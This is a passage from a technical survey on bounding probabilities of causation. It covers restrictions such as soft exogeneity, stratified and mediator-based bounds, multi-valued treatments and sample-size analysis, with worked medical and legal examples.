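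The bounds come from rescaling the permitted range of probabilities to 0–1, applying the Fréchet bounds, and converting the result back to the original scale. For rates of 0.7 and 0.3, a margin of 0.1 narrows the bounds on PNS from 0.40–0.70 to 0.45–0.61. PNS could be 0.40 only if the cause never prevented the effect, and 0.70 only if no case would have the effect both with and without the cause. Neither is possible if every case has some chance of having the effect and some chance of missing it, with or without the cause, because prevention and the effect occurring both ways will then sometimes happen by chance.

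Larger margins narrow the interval further. The largest margin these rates allow is 0.3. Every case must then have exactly a 70% chance of the outcome with the cause and a 30% chance without it, so PNS is 0.49 again.

### Soft exogeneity

The second restriction, **soft exogeneity**, limits confounding. It requires that in every background state, the chance of receiving the cause is within δ of the overall share of cases that receive it. If δ is 0, the cause is as good as randomly assigned. If δ is large enough, the condition excludes nothing and the bounds are the same as the Tian–Pearl bounds.

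In the headache survey, half of all people took aspirin, including 80% of those with severe headaches and 20% of those with mild ones, so δ is 0.3. An analyst who knows this limit but has no data on severity can use the trial and survey together to narrow PNS from 0.40–0.58 to 0.40–0.50, and PN from 0.69–1 to 0.69–0.86. The survey shows that takers and decliners respond differently. If everyone has between a 20% and an 80% chance of taking aspirin, the hidden groups behind this difference must differ even more than takers and decliners do, which leaves less room for uncertainty within each group.

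A wrong guess at δ can produce a precise but false answer. With δ at 0.2, the same data pass Watson and Beckers' test and the interval for PNS shrinks to exactly 0.40, but the true value is 0.45 if severity is the only background cause. The test checks only whether some model with that δ fits the data, so passing it doesn't show that the true model has that δ. Watson and Beckers make the same point about the margin condition, and suggest guessing cautiously or reporting the bounds for a range of values.

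### A treatment decision

Watson and Beckers apply their approach to the dispute over whether doctors should use PNS to choose treatments. They consider a rule that recommends treatment only if the probability of benefit, PNS, is more than three times the probability of harm. In the trial used throughout that debate, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. The probability of benefit therefore exceeds the probability of harm by 0.28, so the rule recommends treatment whenever the probability of harm is below 0.14.

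Dawid and Senn object that such rules rarely give an answer because the data don't determine the probability of harm. But in their example that probability is at most 0.12, so the rule recommends treatment without needing the exact figure.

For a harder case, Watson and Beckers keep the trial but invent a different survey, in which 28% of people take the treatment and recover, 42% take it and stay ill, 14% decline it and recover, and 16% decline it and stay ill. They also assume **stochastic monotonicity**, which means that treatment never lowers anyone's chance of recovery. This is weaker than ordinary monotonicity because someone whose chance rises from 30% to 70% could still, by chance, stay ill with the treatment when they would have recovered without it.

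| Data and assumptions | Probability of benefit | Probability of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0.28 to 0.49 | 0 to 0.21 | Undecided |
| Trial and survey | 0.28 to 0.44 | 0 to 0.16 | Undecided |
| With stochastic monotonicity | 0.28 to 0.395 | 0 to 0.115 | Treat |
| With monotonicity | 0.28 | 0 | Treat |

The new assumption settles the decision, but anyone who accepts it already has a good reason to treat. If treatment never lowers a patient's chance of recovery, any remaining "harm" is due to chance. Suppose a useless pill leaves everyone with a 50% chance of recovery. If each patient's outcomes with and without the pill are independent, a quarter of patients would recover only without it and count as "harmed", while another quarter would recover only with it and count as "benefiting". Watson and Beckers recognize that a threshold designed for deterministic models is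 therefore stricter than intended, and suggest using a useless treatment as a baseline for setting it. How much weight harm deserves is a separate question, which *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) argues is for the decision-maker to answer, not the statistician.

### How much the restrictions narrow real intervals

To measure the gains, Watson and Beckers fitted random models to real data and then hid one variable, so they knew the true answers within each model. The first data set has 48,842 records of people's education and income. The cause is having a bachelor's degree, the effect is earning more than $50,000, and the hidden variable is whether the person is over 45. The correct margin is about 0.122. Using it narrowed the interval for PN from a width of 0.344 to 0.069, the interval for PS from 0.190 to 0.034, and the interval for PNS from 0.161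 to 0.030.

These reductions of roughly 80% are optimistic because age is surely not the only hidden influence on income. Accounting for others can only push people's chances closer to 0 or 1, which makes the correct margin smaller. Gains were still substantial at margins of 0.1 and 0.05.

The second data set comes from JOBS II, a trial that offered a job-search program to randomly chosen unemployed workers in Michigan. The outcome is based on symptoms of depression, and the hidden variable is depression at the start of the trial. Without restrictions, the intervals for PN and PS covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Soft exogeneity with the correct δ, about 0.0125, made all three intervals about 40% narrower. In 18 further simulated populations, the median reductions in width were around 45% for the margin condition and between 24% and 32% for soft exogeneity.

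All these figures use the correct margin or δ, which a real analyst wouldn't know. They show how much a true assumption helps, but they are not evidence that such assumptions hold for education or job training.

### What one has to believe about chance

The choice among these answers depends on what one thinks would have happened to chance events if the cause had been different. If hidden facts such as a patient's genes determine the outcome, they stay the same in the imagined case, and the probability is known only to lie within the interval unless one can rule out that the cause ever prevents the outcome. If the outcome is pure chance, the random semantics in effect treats the outcome in the imagined case as a new random draw.

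Drawing the outcome again can make PN high for a rare effect even when the exposure barely changes the risk. Suppose an illness strikes 1% of unexposed people by chance, and an exposure raises the risk to 1.01%. With no latent variables, PN is P(y' | x'), or 0.99, because a sick worker would almost certainly be healthy on a new draw without the exposure. The excess risk ratio is only about 0.01. If the exposure had no effect, it would not be a cause, so the original draw would stand and PN would be 0. A court that used this formula would find nearly any exposure responsible for a rare illness if it changed the risk even slightly.

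A user of the product formula must therefore assume that the model includes every cause and that the remaining randomness would be independent under the other condition. Beckers considers the first assumption realistic mainly for systems that people build, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes. A language model that picks words at random qualifies if one ignores the deterministic number generator it uses to pick them. The product formula is hard to defend for patients, because nobody can list all the causes of a patient's recovery. The Tian–Pearl interval is valid whether or not outcomes are partly random.

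## What do covariates, causal diagrams and many-valued variables change?

The Tian–Pearl bounds use only data on the cause and the effect. Most studies also record other variables, such as patients' ages or disease stage, and researchers often know something about how the cause works. Both kinds of information can narrow the bounds on PN, PS and PNS, even without the assumption of monotonicity. New formulas are needed when there are more than two treatments or more than two possible outcomes.

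### Computing the bounds within strata

A covariate divides the population into strata, which are groups of cases with the same covariate value. In *Causes of Effects* (2022), Mueller, Li and Pearl imagine a vaccine trial in a population with two ancestry groups of equal size, here called A and B.

| | Ancestry A | Ancestry B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive if vaccinated | 75% | 25% | 50% |
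| Survive if unvaccinated | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| **PNS from the trial** | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.50 |

PNS for everyone is the average of PNS in the two strata, so it must lie between the average of their lower limits and the average of their upper limits. These averages are 0.275 and 0.50, a narrower range than the 0.10 to 0.50 in the last column.

The extra information comes from looking at each ancestry separately. In a group of 200 people, 100 of each ancestry, vaccinating everyone would add 55 survivors of ancestry A and lose 35 of ancestry B. The overall figures show only the net gain of 20 in 200, which gives a lower bound of 0.10. The separate figures show that at least 55 people of ancestry A would survive only if vaccinated, whatever the vaccine does to the others, which raises the bound to 55 in 200, or 0.275.

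The Tian–Pearl lower limit is the largest of a short list of terms, and the upper limit is the smallest of another. The overall formula uses the same term for everybody, but the stratified formula can use a different one in each stratum, so the stratified bounds are never wider, as Mueller proves. A limit improves exactly when no single term is the tightest in every stratum. In the example, the lower limit rises because the largest term is the difference between the arms for ancestry A and zero for ancestry B. The upper limit stays at 0.50 because the survival rate with the vaccine is the smallest term in both strata.

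Kuroki and Cai point out that a covariate can narrow the bounds even if it affects only the outcome and so is not a source of confounding. Such a covariate can therefore be worth recording even in a randomized trial.

Someone who knows her ancestry should use the bounds for her own stratum. If her ancestry is A, her chance of benefiting is between 0.55 and 0.75, entirely outside the interval for the whole population. Mueller and colleagues explain that the two intervals concern different questions, one about a random member of the population and the other about a random person of ancestry A. Extra information can therefore move the interval, even though we expect it to make the interval narrower. The averaged interval is for people whose ancestry is unknown, or for a health agency that wants to know how many people the vaccine would save.

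### Crediting and blaming a drug

For PN, the average instead weights each stratum by P(z | x, y), that stratum's share of the cases in which both the cause and the effect occurred. Mueller gives the example of a drug that may cause months of severe pain. Half of the people who take it have a certain medical condition, which we assume accounts for all the confounding.

| | Pain with the drug | Pain without the drug |
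|---|---|---|
| With the condition | 60% | 20% |
| Without the condition | 40% | 80% |

Of 100 people who took the drug, 50 have pain, and 50 would have had pain without it. These totals allow any PN from 0 to 1. Splitting the takers by whether they have the condition narrows this range. Of the 50 with the condition, 30 have pain and 10 would have had pain without the drug, so the drug caused between 20 and 30 of these cases. Of the 50 without the condition, 20 have pain and 10 would have been free of pain without the drug, so it caused at most 10 of these cases. The drug therefore caused between 20 and 40 of the 50 cases, and PN is between 0.4 and 0.8.

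Mueller thinks this is enough for a patient to pursue the manufacturer when she doesn't know whether she has the condition. She might still lose, since the interval includes values below one half. A test for the condition could decide the matter, because PN is at least two thirds for patients who have it and at most one half for those who don't.

Stratifying can also weaken a manufacturer's claim. Mueller and colleagues describe a hypothetical survey in which 68% of people who took a drug recovered, compared with 54% of people who didn't take it.

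| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Women who recovered | 1 of 110 | 13 of 120 |
| Men who recovered | 313 of 354 | 114 of 116 |

The drug looks good overall only because men are more likely to take it and more likely to recover. If sex is the only confounder, adjusting for it and using the general bounds puts PNS between 0 and 0.297. Computing the bounds separately for each sex lowers the upper limit to about 0.015. Hardly any women recover with the drug, and nearly all men recover without it, so the drug can cure few people of either sex. Of the 314 takers who recovered, at most about seven did so because of the drug.

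### The breast-cancer data

Kuroki and Cai apply their stratified bounds to 192 patients from a breast-cancer registry in northern Alberta. The cause x is a high receptor level, the effect y is death, and the strata are the three stages at diagnosis. PNS is the share of patients who would die with a high receptor level and survive with a low one. Patients with a high level died less often at every stage, so the lower limit is 0 with or without stratifying. Stratifying lowers the upper limit for PNS from 0.237 to 0.168 and the upper limit for PN from 1 to about 0.78.

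| Stage | Died, high level | Died, low level | Upper limit for PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 55 (9%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 0.09 |
| 2 | 17 of 74 (23%) | 9 of 22 (41%) | 0.23 |
| 3 | 9 of 15 (60%) | 12 of 14 (86%) | 0.14 |

The whole improvement comes from stage 3. In the first two stages, the tighter limit is the death rate with a high level, as it is in the overall formula. At stage 3 that rate is 60%, but only 14% of patients with a low level survived, so at most 14% could die with a high level and survive with a low one.

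That 14% is two patients out of 14, and strata this small create further problems. The calculation also assumes that stage at diagnosis accounts for all the confounding between receptor level and survival, and that receptor level doesn't affect stage at diagnosis. If tumors with different receptor levels grow at different speeds, stage is partly an effect of receptor level, and the stratified bounds may be wrong.

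### Variables that the cause affects

Suppose a drug works only by lowering blood pressure, and patients recover if and only if their pressure is low. In a trial, 90% of treated patients and 10% of untreated patients end up with low pressure, so PNS is between 0.8 and 0.9. If we stratify by blood pressure at the end of the trial, everyone with low pressure recovers and nobody with high pressure does, whether treated or not, so the stratified formula gives a PNS of exactly 0.

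The formula fails because the drug changes which patients belong to each stratum. The low-pressure stratum contains nine tenths of the treated patients and one tenth of the untreated ones, so the two groups within it are no longer similar. Mueller and colleagues therefore require that the strata not be defined using any descendant of the cause, meaning any variable that the cause affects directly or through other variables.

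Kuroki and Cai, by contrast, allow intermediate variables such as blood pressure to define strata. Their algebra is correct if P(y_x | z) refers to people whose blood pressure is z before anyone intervenes. A trial doesn't measure this quantity, because assigning people to the drug changes their pressure.

### Using a mediator properly

A variable that carries the effect of the cause, such as blood pressure in the last example, is called a mediator. Data on mediators can still narrow the bounds if a causal diagram shows how they fit in. Mueller and colleagues consider a drug that can affect recovery only through acute inflammation. No hidden factor influences more than one of the three variables. Inflammation occurs in 10% of patients with or without the drug. Half of the patients with inflammation recover, and so do half of those without it.

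The recovery rate is 50% with or without the drug, so the Tian–Pearl interval for PNS is 0 to 0.5. But the drug can affect recovery only by changing whether a patient has inflammation. At most 10% of patients have inflammation only with the drug, and at most another 10% have it only without the drug. In each of these groups, at most half would recover with the drug and stay ill without it, so PNS is at most 0.1.

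For a mediator with any number of levels, the new upper limit is

PNS ≤ Σ min{P(z | x), P(w | x')} · min{P(y | z), P(y' | w)},

where the sum runs over all pairs of different levels z and w. The first factor limits how many cases would have level z with the cause and level w without it. The second limits how many of those would have the effect at z but not at w. The two factors can be multiplied because no hidden factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. The older limits still apply, since they are sometimes lower.

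A mediator with two levels cannot raise the lower bound. Mueller shows that the smallest possible share of cases that benefit through it equals the difference between the two outcome rates, which the Tian–Pearl formula already includes.

Mueller and colleagues also remark that PNS would be 0 for a patient known to get inflammation with the drug. This is wrong because it holds the mediator, inflammation, fixed, as in the blood-pressure example. Such a patient might have no inflammation without the drug, so PNS could be as high as one half.

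Mediators have a practical advantage over covariates. A patient often knows her covariates, such as her age or medical history, and should then use the bounds for her own stratum. But before she takes a drug, nobody knows the value of a mediator such as her body's reaction to it, so data from earlier patients are the best available guide.

The limit above holds only if the cause has no other way of influencing the effect. If the drug also acts on recovery directly, it can help patients whose inflammation it doesn't change. A similar but weaker limit applies in that case. Mueller and colleagues compared the methods on 100,000 randomly generated distributions for each kind of diagram.

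| Extra information | Average width of Tian–Pearl interval | Average width with extra information | Intervals narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate that the cause does not affect | 0.267 | 0.220 | 86% |
| Covariate that removes all confounding | 0.220 | 0.167 | 75% |
| Mediator that carries the whole effect | 0.261 | 0.167 | 100% |
| Mediator that carries part of the effect | 0.229 | 0.224 | 13% |

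Random distributions may not resemble real ones, so these figures are mainly useful for comparing the rows. The largest gain also requires the strongest assumptions. Randomizing the drug guarantees that nothing confounds its effects, but a hidden factor such as general frailty could still influence both inflammation and recovery.

### When only part of the diagram is known

Stratifying by several covariates at once requires data on how they occur together. Suppose one hospital records patients' ages and another records their sex, but neither records both. An analyst could compute the stratified bounds for each covariate separately and keep the tighter limits. Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, instead use both sets of data in a single calculation.

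The method extends the linear program behind the Tian–Pearl bounds. Its unknowns are the shares of the population with each combination of response type, treatment received, age and sex. The first hospital's data fix certain totals of these shares for each age, and the second hospital's data fix certain totals for each sex. A solver then finds the smallest and largest PNS among all populations that match both datasets. The analyst must know that the treatment affects none of the covariates, but need not know how the covariates affect one another.

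In Xie and Li's simulations, combining covariates in this way narrowed the bounds only slightly more than using them one at a time. In the simulations with six covariates, the average Tian–Pearl interval was 0.397 wide. Using the best single covariate for each limit reduced the width to 0.325, and using all six together reduced it to 0.317.

Xie and Li's method can also combine a mediator with covariates that remove the confounding. In a simulation with one of each, the Tian–Pearl bounds had an average width of 0.283, compared with 0.242 using the covariate alone and 0.231 using both. Adding the mediator narrowed the interval in about a quarter of the cases.

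Adding a mediator makes the calculation much harder. Its independence from other variables is expressed by equations that multiply unknowns together, so the program is no longer linear. Xie and Li warn that a solver may then stop at a local optimum, a solution better than its neighbors but not the best overall. The reported interval could then be too narrow, because the solver would have missed the populations with the most extreme values of PNS. They leave the search for approximations that are guaranteed to be safe to future work.

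### Three treatments and three outcomes

Li and Pearl's *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2024) describes an elderly cancer patient who must choose among surgery, chemotherapy and radiation. Each treatment may cure him, kill him or have no effect. He wants to know the joint probability that radiation would cure him, surgery would kill him and chemotherapy would have no effect.

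A response type must now list an outcome for every treatment. With n treatments and n possible outcomes, each of the n entries can take n values, so there are n^n response types. Each type splits into n groups according to the treatment people actually received, so the linear program has n^n · n unknowns. That is 8 for two values, as before, 81 for three, 1,024 for four and 100 billion for ten. A solver can handle the small cases, but deriving a general formula means listing all the corners of the permitted region, which soon becomes impractical.

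Li and Pearl avoid the program by working recursively. To bound the probability that three conditions all hold, they first bound the probability that two of them hold, then combine the result with the third using Fréchet bounds and consistency. Every step is valid, but different populations may reach the limits at different steps, so the final limits may be wider than necessary. For the cancer patient, Li and Pearl get an interval from 0 to 0.099.

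Their data allow a better lower limit. The table scales the trial to 900 patients, the size of their survey.

| Number of patients | Surgery: death | Chemotherapy: no effect | Radiation: cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have this outcome if everyone got the treatment | 639 | 552 | 567 |
| Chose the treatment | 265 | 346 | 289 |
| Chose it and had this outcome | 7 | 10 | 72 |
| Did not choose it but would have this outcome with it | 632 | 542 | 495 |
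| Did not choose it and would not have this outcome with it | 3 | 12 | 116 |

The upper limit comes from the third row. A patient who meets all three conditions must have died if he chose surgery, seen no effect if he chose chemotherapy, and recovered if he chose radiation. Only 7 + 10 + 72 = 89 patients fit this pattern, so the upper limit is 89/900, or about 0.099.

The lower limit comes from the 72 patients who chose radiation and were cured. They all avoided both surgery and chemotherapy. Only three of the patients who avoided surgery would have survived it, and only 12 of those who avoided chemotherapy would have had an outcome other than "no effect" with it. So at most 15 of the 72 fail at least one of the other two conditions, and at least 57 meet all three. The probability is therefore at least 57/900, or 0.063.

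The patient can have an excellent reason to choose radiation even if the other two treatments are unlikely to fail in exactly the ways he named. In Li and Pearl's trial, radiation cured 63% of patients, chemotherapy 10% and surgery 2%. Their conclusion that he should not consider radiation therefore does not follow from the low upper limit.

### The general formula

*Identification of Probabilities of Causation* replaces the recursion with closed-form formulas. One of its examples concerns the share of patients with high blood pressure who would do well on the first of three treatments, badly on the second and moderately on the third. The recursion puts this share between 0.428 and 0.588, and the new formulas put it between 0.509 and 0.588. The new lower limit shows that more than half of patients would respond this way.

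The theorem for PNS concerns the probability that a case would have outcome y_1 under treatment x_1, outcome y_2 under x_2, and so on for k of the n treatments. For each treatment j, the rows of the cancer table correspond to these shares of the population:

- a_j, who would have outcome y_j if everyone received x_j
- c_j, who received x_j
- b_j, who received x_j and had y_j
- d_j = a_j − b_j, who did not receive x_j but would have y_j with it
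- s_j = 1 − c_j − d_j, who did not receive x_j and would not have y_j with it.

Let M be the share of people whose own treatment and outcome do not rule them out. It is the sum of b_1 to b_k, plus everyone who received a treatment that the question does not mention. The bounds are

PNS ≥ max{0, M − Σ_j s_j, max_i (b_i − Σ_{j≠i} s_j)}

PNS ≤ min{M, min_j a_j, min_I Σ_{j∈I} d_j / (|I| − 1)}.

Here I stands for any set of two or more of the k conditions, and |I| is the number of conditions in it.

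The last upper limit works by counting people more than once. Someone who meets every condition belongs to the group d_j for every treatment except the one he received, so adding up the groups in I counts him at least |I| − 1 times. The conditions in I must all be different because, as Shu and Li point out, repeating one would give a false limit. A person who received x_j is not in d_j, so counting that group again does not add to the number of times he is counted.

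With two treatments and two outcomes, the formula reduces to the Tian–Pearl bounds. Set x_1 = x, y_1 = y, x_2 = x' and y_2 = y'. Then M is P(x, y) + P(x', y'), which is K in the earlier formulas, and the other terms become

M − s_1 − s_2 = P(y_x) − P(y_x')

b_1 − s_2 = P(y) − P(y_x')

b_2 − s_1 = P(y_x) − P(y)

d_1 + d_2 = P(y_x) + P(y'_x') − K.

Together with 0, a_1 = P(y_x), a_2 = P(y'_x') and M = K, these are the eight terms of the Tian–Pearl bounds on PNS.

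### Proving that the formula is sharp

*Identification of Probabilities of Causation* proves that its bounds are valid for any number of values. It checks sharpness numerically for three and four values, finds that the bounds match those from the linear program, and conjectures that they match in general. Shu and Li later proved the conjecture.

Shu and Li first shrink the linear program. Answering the question requires knowing which of the k conditions a person meets, but not the person's full list of outcomes. There are 2^k possible sets of conditions, so 2^k · n unknowns are enough for PNS. For a question about two of ten treatments, this reduces 100 billion unknowns to 40. They show that any solution of the small program extends to a solution of the full one with the same PNS, so the bounds are just as tight.

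For the upper limit, Shu and Li group the people who meet all the conditions by the treatment they received. The data limit how many people can be in each group. Shu and Li show that a total number of such people can be split between the groups within these limits exactly when it is no greater than any of the three upper limits in the formula. They then construct a population in which the total equals the smallest of the three.

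The lower limit is harder to find because the groups can no longer be treated separately. Making PNS small requires keeping the people who meet one condition apart from those who meet the others, but moving people out of one treatment group puts them into another, where they may overlap again. Shu and Li model this as a network flow. The people in d_j flow from each condition into the treatment groups, and each group can take a certain number before some of them must meet all the conditions at once. PNS is lowest when the groups take as many people as possible.

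By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow through a network equals the smallest capacity of any cut, a set of links whose removal would stop the flow. This network has 2^k cuts to check, one for each set of conditions. Because no s_j can be negative, we can ignore all but k + 2 of these cuts. The remaining cuts give the terms in the lower limit: zero, M − Σ_j s_j, and one term for each of the k conditions.

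The same proof covers the many-valued versions of PN and PS, which concern people whose treatment and outcome are already known. Suppose the cancer patient has chosen radiation and been cured, and asks whether surgery would have killed him and chemotherapy would have done nothing. Between 57 and all 72 of the patients like him would have had those outcomes, so the probability is between 0.79 and 1. Before he chose a treatment, the probability of all three outcomes was at most 0.099.

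## How far can bounds estimated from limited data be trusted?

The formulas for PN, PS and PNS take exact probabilities, but real studies give only estimates. Tian and Pearl acknowledge this in their drug lawsuit example, where they conclude that the drug certainly killed Mr. A, "barring sample errors". With studies of ordinary size, sampling error would be large enough to invalidate that conclusion.

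### Rare outcomes magnify errors

In the lawsuit, the lower limit for PN is a difference of 0.001 between two death rates, divided by P(x, y), which is also 0.001. Dividing by 0.001 multiplies any error in the death rates by 1,000. If 14.5 of every 1,000 untreated trial patients had died instead of 14, the limit would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the family could no longer show that the drug "more probably than not" killed Mr. A.

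Chance alone causes much larger errors than half a death per 1,000. If the trial had 1,000 patients in each arm and the survey covered 2,000 people, the number of deaths in the untreated arm would typically be off by nearly four. The 95% margin of error for the lower limit would be about 9, although PN cannot be below 0 or above 1. Reducing the margin to 0.5 would take about 320,000 patients in each arm and 640,000 people in the survey.

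The problem is milder when more cases have both the cause and the effect. In Dawid and Senn's example, P(x, y) is 0.20, so dividing by it makes errors only five times larger. The formulas for PNS involve no division, so they don't magnify errors in this way.

### Noise makes the interval too narrow

A trial's lower limit for PNS is the recovery rate with treatment minus the rate without it, or zero if that difference is negative. Suppose a drug has no effect on anyone and half of all patients recover with or without it. In a trial with 100 patients in each arm, the treated patients will do better by luck nearly half the time, and the limit will be positive. When they do worse, the limit is zero rather than negative, so the errors don't cancel. Averaged over many such trials, the lower limit is about 3%, although the true PNS is zero.

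Stratifying makes this bias worse. If we split the same patients into ten strata, with ten treated and ten untreated patients in each, the average lower limit rises to about 9%. Stratified bounds computed from estimates can therefore be narrower just because of noise.

Upper limits have the opposite bias, because the smallest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. The estimated interval is therefore too narrow on average. The bias is negligible when one term in the formula is clearly the tightest, and largest when two terms are equal or nearly equal.

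### How many cases are enough?

In 2022, Li, Mao and Pearl worked out how many cases would estimate the bounds on PNS to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. The hardest term to estimate is an upper limit that combines four probabilities:

P(y_x) − P(y_x') + P(x, y') + P(x', y).

The margin of error for a single share estimated from m cases is at most 0.98/√m, and it is largest when the share is one half. Li, Mao and Pearl added up the four margins, which gives a total of at most

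1.96 · (1/√m + 1/√n)

for m trial cases and n survey cases. A total of 0.05 requires 6,147 cases of each kind. They considered 1,537 enough in practice, but in their simulations some estimated lower limits were above the true PNS even at that size.

Adding the margins is too cautious, because it assumes that all four estimates are off by the maximum in the worst direction at once. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, use the delta method, which works out the error of a formula from the errors of the estimates in it. Errors in separate samples are independent and partly cancel, so one adds their variances instead of their margins. With the trial split equally between its arms, the margin is at most

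1.96 · √(1/m + 1/(4n)).

For a margin of 0.05, this requires 1,921 cases of each kind, less than a third of the 6,147 in the 2022 derivation. The full reduction is even larger, because the 2022 derivation needs 6,147 people in *each* arm of the trial, while the new figure covers both arms together.

We can apply the same method to Li and Pearl's vaccine example, which has 1,500 people in each trial arm and 1,500 in the survey. The upper limit for PNS is 0.53 − 0.48 + 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.41. The last two figures come from the same survey, so we treat them as a single share of 0.36. The standard error is

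√[(0.53 · 0.47 + 0.48 · 0.52 + 0.36 · 0.64) / 1,500] ≈ 0.022,

and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.043. The lower limit is P(y_x) − P(y) = 0.53 − 0.20 = 0.33, with a margin of 0.032. Allowing for sampling error, PNS could be anywhere from about 0.30 to 0.45, a range nearly twice as wide as the reported 0.33 to 0.41.

This calculation is valid only if one term is clearly the tightest. That holds for the vaccine, where the next-lowest upper limit is 0.52. If two terms tie, the error no longer follows a bell curve, and the ordinary bootstrap, which recomputes the bound on resampled data, also fails. Cheng and colleagues handle ties by simulating small errors in the estimated probabilities and measuring how far each one moves the bound. They argue that exact ties are so rare that the simpler method is usually fine. But in a small sample, two terms that are close cause much the same problem.

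No similar rule can cover PN or PS, because P(x, y) and P(x', y') can be arbitrarily small. In the lawsuit, the court would learn almost nothing about PN from 1,921 cases of each kind.

### Samples from different populations

Larger samples don't help if the trial and the survey describe different populations. In Dawid and Senn's example, 21% of untreated trial patients recover, which gives PN a lower limit of 0.45. If the trial had recruited unusually sick patients, and 30% of the surveyed population would have recovered without treatment, the correct lower limit would be zero. More data from the same trial would not reveal the mistake.

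The partial check described earlier, P(x, y) ≤ P(y_x) ≤ 1 − P(x, y'), and its counterpart for the untreated arm would not reveal it either, because a recovery rate of 21% is well within the range they allow.

The check can also fail by chance when the populations are the same. In the lawsuit, the untreated death rate of 0.014 exactly equals P(x', y), the lowest value the check allows. If these were the true rates, about half of all repetitions of the two studies would violate the check. A rate of 0.0135 in the untreated arm, for example, would give a lower limit for PN of 1.5, which is impossible for a probability. An analyst should therefore compare any violation with the sampling error before concluding that the populations differ.

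A better remedy is to draw both kinds of data from the same group of people. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation from combined experimental and observational data* (Deja, 2026) uses a design that randomly assigns people to three arms. People in one arm must take the treatment, those in another must go without it, and those in the third choose for themselves. The first two arms supply the experimental data and the third the observational data. One still has to assume that the treatment has the same effect whether people are assigned it or choose it, which could be false if, for example, people do better because they got the treatment they wanted.

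### Predicting bounds for small subgroups

Estimating bounds for a particular kind of person requires enough data on such people, and the number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of recorded features. In *Learning Probabilities of Causation from Finite Population Data*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2022) simulated a population with 15 observed yes-or-no features, which can combine in 32,768 ways. They drew five million trial cases and five million survey cases, an average of about 150 of each per combination. They considered 1,300 of each necessary for a precise estimate, and only 529 combinations appeared more often than that in both samples.

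Li and colleagues computed the PNS bounds for these 529 combinations and trained a neural network on 423 of them to predict the bounds from the features. Over all 32,768 combinations, the average error was 0.078 for the lower bound and 0.137 for the upper. They call these errors acceptable given how few examples the network had, but the errors are large for making decisions. *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models* (2025), which tries five kinds of model on the same problem, also requires about 1,300 cases per subgroup.

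In *Learning Probabilities of Causation with Mask-Augmented Data*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) get more examples for training a neural network by leaving some features unspecified. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 complete profiles, but 59,049 groups if each feature can also be left blank. A group such as "women over 60, whatever their other features" combines many profiles, so it is more likely to have enough data. In simulations with 100,000 to 200,000 cases, the network's average error was roughly 0.03, about 80% lower than the error from putting each subgroup's raw frequencies into the formulas.

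In an example of the gain, doctors must decide whether to give a toxic drug to a patient with a rare profile. They should give it only if PNS, here the chance that the drug saves the patient, is at least one half.

| Method | Bounds on PNS | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.22 to 0.27 | Do not treat |
| Raw frequencies for this profile | 1 to 1 | Treat |
| Network trained on complete profiles | 0.35 to 0.59 | Undecided |
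| Network trained with blanks | 0.20 to 0.29 | Do not treat |

The raw frequencies give exactly 1 only if every treated trial patient with this profile survived and every untreated one died, which can easily happen when there are only a few patients. The interval has zero width here because there is almost no data, so its width doesn't show that the probability is known precisely.

The networks give much better answers in these simulations, but their predicted intervals are not bounds in the original sense, because they are not guaranteed to contain the true PNS even if both studies are perfect. The networks also learn from common groups and then make predictions about rare ones, which may respond differently.

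The reported accuracy is also somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues tried different minimum group sizes for the training data and reported the one that came closest to the true bounds. A hospital couldn't do that, because it doesn't know the true bounds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that not knowing them also makes it hard to check the predictions on real data.

### Learning a few strata

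Another approach is to sort people into a few large strata and compute ordinary Tian–Pearl bounds in each. Deja proves that any sorting by features measured before treatment gives valid bounds, apart from sampling error. A poor choice of strata only makes the interval wider than necessary.

The best strata group together people for whom the same terms in the formulas are tightest, even if those people differ in other ways. The formulas for PNS have four lower and four upper terms, which can pair in 16 ways, so 16 strata are always enough to get the full benefit of the features. Fewer are often enough. In one of Deja's simulated populations, the interval for PNS is 0.253 wide without strata, 0.130 using every feature and 0.131 with the best three strata.

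In practice one has to learn the strata from a sample. Deja first fits a model that predicts, from a person's features, how likely each combination of treatment and outcome is in each arm of the study. An algorithm called the information bottleneck then sorts people with similar predictions into the same stratum. It minimizes

I(C; T) − β · I(T; V),

where C stands for the features, T for the stratum and V for the record of a person's arm, treatment and outcome. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term favors simple strata, the second favors strata that predict what happens to people, and β sets the balance.

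In a favorable population with three hidden groups, 85% of the people in each group had the same response type. With 1,500 people across the three arms, the learned strata achieved 80% to 85% of the narrowing possible with all the features. In a population where that share was 60%, they achieved 57% to 71%. With only 300 people, they achieved about half of the possible narrowing in the favorable population and 10% to 17% in the other.

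The predictions matter more than the bottleneck that sorts them. A standard clustering algorithm did almost as well on the same predictions. But when Deja clustered people by their features alone and added features unrelated to the treatment's effect, the strata followed those features and did not narrow the bounds. Sorting people by the predicted size of the treatment effect also failed in this population. The effect is zero both for people who would recover with or without treatment and for people who would recover in neither case, but different terms in the bounds are tightest for each group.

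### Intervals that allow for sampling error

Learned strata don't remove the bias that comes from taking the largest or smallest of several noisy estimates. To avoid it, Deja splits the sample in half, using one half to choose the strata and the term for each, and the other to estimate those terms. The halves then swap roles. Because each choice and its estimates use different data, the errors that affect the choice don't carry over into the estimates. Choosing the wrong term can widen the interval but can't make it false, since every term in the formula is a valid limit on its own.

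Deja compared the resulting 95% confidence intervals with "plug-in" intervals, which put the estimates straight into the formulas. A good interval should contain each end of the true bounds about 95% of the time, because PNS could lie at either end. In the main simulations, the plug-in intervals contained each end between 78.5% and 100% of the time, depending on the strata and sample size, while the new intervals did so between 93% and 100% of the time. The plug-in intervals did worst when terms were tied or close.

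The extra reliability makes the intervals wider. The table gives average widths in the favorable population, with misleading features added.

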